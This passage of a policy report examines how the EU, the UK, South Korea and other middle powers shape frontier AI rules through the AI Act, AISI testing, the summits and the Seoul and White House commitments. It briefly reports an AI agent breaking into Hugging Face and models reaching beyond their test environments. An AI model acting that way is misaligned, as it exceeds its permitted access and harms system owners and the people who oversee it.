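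After the three governments objected, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The timing suggests that their objection caused the change, though its effect is hard to separate from other influences. Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect, and American companies were also lobbying against strict rules.

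The final text suited Mistral in two ways. Developers of free, open-source models, which Mistral often releases, are exempt from some documentation duties unless their models are among the most advanced. The Act presumes that a model is in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and no model Mistral had released by then was near that amount. Both provisions had supporters elsewhere, so neither proves that Mistral influenced the text.

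Mistral lobbied, and one of its founding advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Taylor Wessing attributes the French, German and Italian governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies. But Mistral's lobbying could change the law only because France had a vote. Under EU rules, at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population can block a law. The three had over 45 percent together and needed only one more country.

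France's influence on the EU AI Act is good evidence that domestic AI ambitions can change frontier rules, but not that compute can. In 2023 France had a promising AI company but hardly any of the data centres it would announce 15 months later. It used its position in the EU to loosen the rules, whereas other countries that want influence over frontier AI often hope to tighten them.

### What the Act requires of frontier developers

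Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties:

- They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.
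- They must test it, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as serious cyberattacks.
- They must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is a tenth of South Korea's. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 H100s would reach it in about three days. The Commission can also add models below the threshold if it considers them as capable as those above it. The Act therefore covers frontier models that already exist.

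Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act.

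### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could talk to developers but not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines. In serious cases it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with about $22,000 in South Korea. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

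The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. That is a reasonable start, but the AI Office would struggle to do much more with its 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget, while the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

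In July 2026, days before the powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, criticised Europe's response as "silence".

### What the EU delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that later became law. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

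The delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. As of 2026, the duties on models are in force, but many of the duties on uses are not. This is nearly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023, when they argued for regulating uses and leaving models to codes of conduct.

### Market access compared with chips and compute

The Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its force comes from the threat of exclusion from a market of about 450 million people, which the EU can carry out without a US licence. The Act would apply to OpenAI in the same way if France had no data centres.

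Market access also means the EU doesn't need to link chips to safety in talks with Washington, because the EU writes the safety rules itself and deals directly with the companies. This makes market access the most direct source of influence over frontier developers that middle powers have used so far.

The Act's leverage has limits, which resemble Dylan's conditions for chokepoints. Shutting out a leading model would hurt the European businesses that rely on it, and Mistral would be a poor substitute for some of them. Developers can also choose not to release models in the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation. The Act also cannot secure access to a model, as the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models showed.

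The influence also belongs to the EU rather than France. France could help soften the Act while governments were negotiating it, but the Commission now enforces the rules on general-purpose models, including Mistral's.

### American pressure on EU rules

The Trump administration objects to the EU's digital rules in general. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The AI Act's largest potential fines would also fall mostly on American companies.

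It is unclear whether this pressure has changed the AI Act. The Omnibus left alone the rules that matter most to American model developers, although it might look like a concession to Washington. The Commission tied the delay to missing technical standards, and European companies also stood to gain from it. Pressure could still affect how strictly the AI Office uses its powers, which would be harder to see from outside. Before August, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission, urging it to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the French non-profit SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027.

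## The United Kingdom's compute and model testing

Britain left the EU in 2020, so it has no vote on the AI Act, and its market is less than a sixth the size of the EU's. It has no factory that makes leading-edge chips, and its best-known chip designer, Arm, belongs to SoftBank of Japan. But it has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, often before their release. Since 2025 it has also been trying to attract American companies to build data centres. By early December 2026 the best-known of those projects had stalled, and AISI had lost and regained its early access to American models within three weeks.

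### What the government is paying for

The government already runs the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public supercomputers. In spring 2026 Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, set out a wider programme in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. She argued that Britain should back its own companies and work with other middle powers so that it relied less on a few dominant suppliers. According to Particle.news' *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan*, the main sums were:

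- £100 million for new kinds of AI hardware, through the research agency ARIA
- £100 million to buy chips for public data centres
- £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, to invest in companies and buy from them

Kendall also promised an AI Hardware Plan for June, which would aim to secure British capability at each step from chip design onwards.

These sums are small by industry standards. Mistral borrowed roughly $60,000 per processor to equip its site near Paris. At that rate, £100 million would buy about 2,250 processors, a tenth of the number that one private site in Essex was due to receive. The government may get more influence by spending the money on less common chips, since a public order can keep a small British designer in business, but it will not get much computing power.

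The Sovereign AI Unit works like a venture capital firm, according to the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge. Buying compute is not its main purpose. To build up a British strength in AI for drug design, it has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a London company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet. The investment may well be good industrial policy, but it would do little for a hospital or ministry that lost access to an American model.

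Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that the country have enough capacity at home for "critical inference", meaning running the models that essential services depend on. Any surplus could go to start-ups, universities and a set of technologies shared with other middle powers. The paper advises against trying to out-build the United States or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. Securing critical inference is a sensible target, but it requires a model as well as hardware. The American restrictions of June 2026 applied to models, so a British data centre would have offered no protection without an open or British model to run.

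### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The larger sums were to come from American companies. On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research and export promotion for data centres and AI models. It also mentioned aligning AI policy and developing standards together (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). That is the closest any of these agreements came to giving Britain a part in American AI rules, though "aligning" can mean that the smaller country adjusts to the larger one.

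Alongside the deal, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure. That is about 44 times the three public sums together. According to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* (2026), Microsoft planned to spend $30 billion in Britain between 2025 and 2028. That is roughly 70 percent of the £31 billion if the government counted all of Microsoft's spending.

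The memorandum also depended on "substantive progress" in a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, according to IT Pro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. The United States used that condition within three months. On 16 December Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that Britain would have to make progress in trade talks before the deal could resume, and the British government replied that it wanted to restart talks promptly (Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025)).

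American officials complained about British food standards and digital regulation, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). Their two main digital grievances were the digital services tax, a 2 percent levy on large technology companies such as Google and Amazon, and the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from harmful content. Talks restarted in February 2026, but in late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with no agreement on either grievance. The United States had meanwhile threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

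So the investment gave Washington something to withhold while it pressed Britain over its rules. Washington wanted Britain to give up its digital services tax, which raises about £800 million a year, more than the £700 million total of Kendall's three sums. Giving up the tax might not have secured the data centres, because the two best-known projects ran into trouble over electricity.

### Stargate UK and Loughton

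Stargate UK was the British version of the venture OpenAI was planning in Abu Dhabi. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 processors in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Offtake means buying capacity in another company's data centres, in this case those of the British cloud company Nscale, at several sites including Cobalt Park in north-east England. If the chips were of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 31,000 of them would need 62 to 74 megawatts, less than a tenth of the first gigawatt planned in Abu Dhabi. Data Centre Review questioned whether the project would ever have gone ahead, given how vague OpenAI had been about its scale.

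On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, saying it would move forward under the "right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). OpenAI did not name a regulation, and it was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, so British regulation and energy costs may have been a convenient explanation. Its commitment had never been deep. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026), and an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

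Nscale's other large project was a £2 billion data centre at Loughton, in Essex, with Microsoft as its main customer. It was due to hold 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). These would have needed about 55 megawatts and provided about 55,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 0.3 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026 and somewhat more than Mistral's site near Paris.

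In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of Nscale's Loughton data centre, as Nscale was preparing a $3 billion listing (Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). The site's grid connection had slipped to the 2030s, when the planned chips would be several generations old. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton, and it is looking for ways to keep the project going (Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

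France has had similar delays, but it can offer surplus nuclear power while it extends its grid. Britain has expensive power and a slow grid, so it is badly placed to benefit if hosting gives a country influence because American companies cannot build enough at home. There is no public sign that Britain has asked for anything on AI rules in return for a site.

### How the institute tests models

AISI has been more useful to Britain abroad. The government set it up in November 2023, after the Bletchley summit. Leading developers voluntarily give it new models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel them and would need legislation to get it.

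Access before release matters because flaws are easiest to fix before outsiders can exploit them. AISI tries to find out what a model can do and how people might misuse it. It uses Inspect, an evaluation framework it wrote and released as open source so that other testers can run the same kinds of test. In April 2026 AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said the result had made many other countries "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

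Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the annual report of AISI's parent department, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. This is good evidence that the testers are competent and that developers give them enough access to find real problems. It is weaker evidence of influence, because it doesn't show what the companies changed in response, and developers have their own reasons to fix security holes. Stronger evidence would be a case where AISI's findings led a company to delay a release it wanted to go ahead with.

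Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it needs skilled people far more than power stations, and it has recruited them on lower salaries than the private sector offers. The July Chatham House paper says the institute gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". Spending the same money on processors would have given the government a very small and shrinking share of the world's compute.

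### Seventeen days without early access

On 22 September 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump at the United Nations in New York. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he used his first speech there to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States and a push for global AI rules through the G20. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

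The Office of the National Cyber Director requested a US review before the UK tests, and a British official confirmed the request the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. He also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies." Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the government on wider access (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

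The security argument was plausible on its face. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House was weighing the cyber risks of more capable models after a series of incidents. Sharing a model that can break into computers is dangerous before anyone has patched the vulnerabilities it finds. But AISI is one of the bodies best able to find those vulnerabilities, and its staff work for a close intelligence ally.

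On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, treats this as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a general change of mind in Washington. It may also have followed private British lobbying, or the end of the American review for which the request was meant to allow time. Nobody has reported a British concession. Data centres are unlikely to explain the reversal, since OpenAI had paused its project six months before and Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton became public a week later.

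AISI's access does not meet Dylan's first condition for leverage, that the other side cannot easily replace the asset. American agencies can test models too, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Developers get expert testing and some credibility from AISI, which gives them good reason to cooperate but not to defy the White House.

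Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU can restrict sales of a model that breaks its rules. Such a law might not have helped much in September, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain. It would be more useful for models on general release, which companies want to sell to British customers and which the American government has already allowed abroad.

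### Whether American investment has limited British rules

Critics of the American deals fear that a government so keen on investment will avoid regulating the investors. Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, argues that Britain must choose between building institutions able to shape AI rules and accepting foreign technology on other people's terms. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, sees the deal's suspension as proof that the post-Brexit strategy of attracting American money while keeping regulatory independence is fragile. Fattahi adds that relying on American cloud companies makes it hard to switch suppliers.

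The British record on tax and online safety does not support the fear. Britain lost some momentum on investment but kept its rules. The government kept the digital services tax while the deal was frozen. In June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media, going further than Australia had, and the US embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms. In October, the magazine Business Matters reported Microsoft's exit from Loughton and, on the same day, that the competition regulator was proposing tougher oversight of the company.

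The record on AI developers is different, since the promised AI bill has not become law and AISI still relies on goodwill. In February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Both came seven months before the Tech Prosperity Deal, so the deal cannot have caused them, although the hope of good relations with a new US administration might have. The new name also fits some of the institute's work, since its most widely noticed test of 2026 was about hacking.

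The most direct evidence of deference is PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026), which reports that days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies. It is unclear whether that covered an AI law or only taxes, and diplomats tend to reassure others about an incoming leader. Still, it does suggest that they expected Washington to be watching.

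The UK may also lack such a law for a domestic reason. The government can already test models without one, and a minister might reasonably worry that companies legally obliged to cooperate would give inspectors only the legal minimum. The events of September weakened that argument. Voluntary access lasts only as long as both the company and its government are willing, and a law would at least have removed the company's choice.

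If investment has narrowed Britain's choices, it has probably made new rules for AI developers seem not worth a quarrel, while older rules with strong public support survived. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the order in which events happened.

### The case for Britain as convener

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate on AI and that Britain should help them do it. The best argument for this role is that Britain already does part of the job. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that Britain had become coordinator of the international network of these bodies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the government's reason,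 calling trust in AI "a necessity". In April Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners and said Britain would publish its best practice on evaluating models at the network's July meeting.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They want it to study how to verify claims about AI systems and how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. This research would be useful if rival countries ever agreed on limits, since each would need to check what the other was doing.

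Under their other proposal, AISI could help set the requirements for British firms that test AI systems commercially, and an accreditation body could then certify those firms. Britain's AI assurance industry already employs about 12,500 people, and the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If Inspect became the standard tool worldwide, British testers would help decide what counts as a proper test.

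This resembles the influence that CSIS urged South Korea to seek through standards and platforms instead of exports. Its value as leverage is limited because Inspect is open-source and Britain could not take it away from anyone. Britain's influence would come from others choosing to keep using its methods. There is a precedent in the British government website, gov.uk, whose code many friendly countries have copied.

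British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes that the government's new AI Taskforce, modelled on the unit that bought Covid vaccines, make Britain's access to AI valuable to both Washington and the leading developers, while preparing for the loss of that access. The taskforce would draw on Britain's technical talent, safety expertise and weight among middle powers. This is a more realistic account of the purpose of convening middle powers, though Britain would be using other countries' trust to bargain with the United States.

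Britain's dependence on Washington makes it a weaker convener. For 17 days Britain, which coordinates the testing network, could not count on seeing the most important models. Its partners had no reason to think they would have done better, and they may still prefer a coordinator with some access over one with none. But a neutral coordinator has to be able to publish an unfavourable finding about an American model without worrying about losing access to the next one, and AISI has no legal protection if it publishes such a finding.

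Other European countries also need Britain less on rules, since France and Germany can act through the EU, which already has binding powers over developers and a larger market. Britain has more to offer them in technical knowledge and in practical projects, where scale matters. The July Chatham House paper suggests common cloud standards within NATO, so that allies can pool their demand and avoid being tied to one supplier. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a similar case for Britain and Canada to work together on deploying AI, since both have expertise but neither has the scale to use it alone.

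The G20 is a harder test because its members include the United States and China. Burnham wants to use it to win support for global AI rules, which Trump rejects. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but needs the support of both superpowers. The G20 president can set the agenda and draft the text, as Japan did at the G7 in 2023, but Britain would be asking for more than Japan did, and the White House is less willing now.

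## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Burnham's hopes for the G20 have a British precedent. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, one of his predecessors, held the first international AI summit, and South Korea, France and India held the next three. Each host got governments to sign a text, and some also got promises from the companies that build frontier models. South Korea had a strong position in memory chips and France had surplus electricity, while Britain and India had much less to offer in either. If chips or compute gave a host more say, the companies should have promised more in South Korea and France than in Britain and India. This account covers events up to 6 December 2026.

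### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Sunak's government wanted to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It also wanted the United States and China to attend. Both did, and both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), along with 26 other countries and the EU.

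The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that developers bear an especially strong responsibility for safety. They resolved to share research, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. No government had to pass a law, test a model or spend money. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed on the same terms as Kenya and Rwanda, which have hardly any chip industry.

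Britain also obtained a more practical commitment from four major developers, who agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But the arrangement survived and became the basis of the AI Security Institute's work.

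British compute is a poor explanation for this. At the summit, the government announced it would raise spending on public supercomputers to £300 million, a trivial sum for the companies involved. Britain's stronger advantages were that it had moved early, had Google DeepMind in London, and was setting up a team that could do the testing. American developers had already promised the White House that July that they would allow outside testing, so Britain mostly secured a place for its own testers.

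### What companies promised in Seoul

South Korea co-hosted the second summit with Britain on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its government wanted to add innovation and inclusion to the safety agenda. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign. The declaration was again a statement of intent, but the leaders also agreed to link their national testing bodies, which led to the network Britain now coordinates.

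The companies went further than the governments. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, contains eight commitments. Companies promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release
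- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them
- explain how they would keep risks below the thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one
- keep investing in their ability to do these things
- give people inside the company clear responsibility and enough resources
- tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, and give governments the details too sensitive to publish
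- explain what part outsiders play in checking their work

The companies' strongest promise was not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a document describing its approach to severe risks, before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The commitments give a role mainly to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies should take that government's input on thresholds where appropriate and share sensitive information with it or a body it appoints. For OpenAI and Google, the home government is the US government. South Korea, which hosted the event, has this role only for Naver and Samsung.

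### How well companies have kept the Seoul commitments

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
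| Canada, France, South Korea, UAE | 6 | 3 (Cohere, Naver, G42) | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not count the documents IBM and Samsung published as frameworks for severe risks. IBM's summarises its existing governance, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that failed to keep the promise, and notes that the failure is not specific to Chinese companies.

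Publishing a safety framework is a low bar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks for the French non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have written much better frameworks.

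The low scores have several causes. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could order a pause. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken its promise.

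Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they measured what companies commit to in the documents rather than what they do, and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The comparison with nuclear power is demanding, but the Seoul signatories chose to promise thresholds, so marking them down for vague ones is fair.

There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated two of the frameworks it examined as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. It could not tell whether two others were.

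Companies have weakened their promise to stop more than their other commitments. Reviewers for the institute's July 2026 index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is harder to reconcile with the text. No one is responsible for ruling on such cases, and the text sets no penalty for breaking a commitment.

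### From pledge to law

The strongest argument for the Seoul summit is that lawmakers took up its main idea. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and companies can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must give theirs to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and EU compliance deadlines approached, but still judged the frameworks to have "weak teeth".

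Mistral promised a framework at the Seoul summit and had not published one by late 2025, but it signed the whole EU code. If any of its models falls into the Act's most advanced class, it will have to give the AI Office the kind of framework it promised at Seoul.

Some companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The summit spread the practice, probably to companies such as Naver, G42 and Cohere that were under less public scrutiny than OpenAI.

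South Korea's memory chips do not seem to have helped it secure the commitments. SK Hynix, then the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), did not sign them, presumably because it does not build frontier models. There is no report that Seoul raised chip supplies with any of the signatories. Britain, which makes no HBM, announced the commitments jointly with South Korea. South Korea had also secured its role as host of the next summit while at Bletchley, well before the 2026 memory shortage.

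### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

Macron named the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. He wanted to show that Europe could still compete, and he widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. India co-chaired. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that placed no specific duties on them. The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but the signatories noted those commitments without reviewing them.

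The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance, three weeks into the new administration, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. His government objected to international rules for American companies and probably also disliked the statement's language on inclusion and the environment.

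Britain, which had started the summits, said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he was not aware of the American reasons for not signing. Britain may also have declined to sign because it hoped for good relations with Trump, which may explain why it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month.

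France's electricity helped Macron attract investment around the Paris summit, but the United States still did not sign the summit's declaration, and no developer made a significant new safety commitment in return for a data center site.

### Why Washington signed in New Delhi

India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government wanted AI to serve development, and it sought foreign investment and wider access to computing power for poorer countries. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

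The Americans came back partly because the text had moved towards them. The declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk, an American government technology news outlet, notes that this matches the Trump administration's position. Michael Kratsios used his speech to reject global governance and promote American AI exports, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He offered allies "real AI sovereignty" through buying American technology.

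In New Delhi, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made new voluntary commitments to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both would be useful to India, where hundreds of millions of people use neither English nor the other best-supported languages online. The commitments don't address severe risks or require any company to hold back a model.

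India's bargaining strength was its market. It has more AI users than almost any other country, and American companies want them to become paying customers. India had little compute of its own to offer, so the summit does not support the idea that hosting data centres brings influence over rules.

### How investment displaced safety

| Summit | Governments that signed | What developers promised | Compute investment announced alongside |
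|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 and the EU, including the US and China | Testing before release | £300 million, public money |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 and the EU, including the US | Thresholds, frameworks, no release above the thresholds | No comparable headline sum |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or UK | Little that was new on severe risks | €109 billion for France and €200 billion for the EU |
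| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90, including the US and China | Usage data and testing in more languages | More than $250 billion for India |

The EU's €200 billion is a target for combined public and private money that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, set in Paris. The Indian figure comes from the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. These totals are not comparable, because they cover different periods and kinds of spending, and governments tend to include projects that companies had already planned. Two Indian conglomerates promised about $210 billion between them, Reliance over seven years and Adani by 2035. If Vaishnaw's total includes both promises, foreign companies account for a small part of it.

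Even so, the safety promises became weaker as the investment grew. The investment may not have caused this, since the American government changed in January 2025 and would have resisted strong safety language whoever was paying for data centres. But a host that is courting investors has little reason to press them on rules in the same week. On this evidence, summits are more useful to countries for attracting data centres than for winning concessions in return for hosting them.

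### The White House Accord

The most prominent new commitments by frontier developers in 2026 came from Washington. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The White House lists xAI under its owner, SpaceX.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea for the Trump AI accord while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to Semafor and Politico reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but did not sign it.

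Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the White House published dates the six companies had agreed with its AI task force.

| Layer | What the company must do | Date |
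|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Set up a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls should detect dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent models from breaking into systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord sets no penalties and no deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this approach with Europe's.

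The accord would still fill a gap. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 Seoul frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and that most companies had no senior officer dedicated to risk. An outside auditor who reports to independent directors could find out whether a company follows its own framework, which readers cannot tell from the published documents. But the four layers omit the most demanding part of the Seoul text, a threshold at which a company must stop.

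An earlier set of voluntary commitments gives reason to doubt how much the companies will change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The earliest signatories generally did best, and the study suggests that their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, they would have done some of what they promised anyway.

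### Whether any middle power had a part in it

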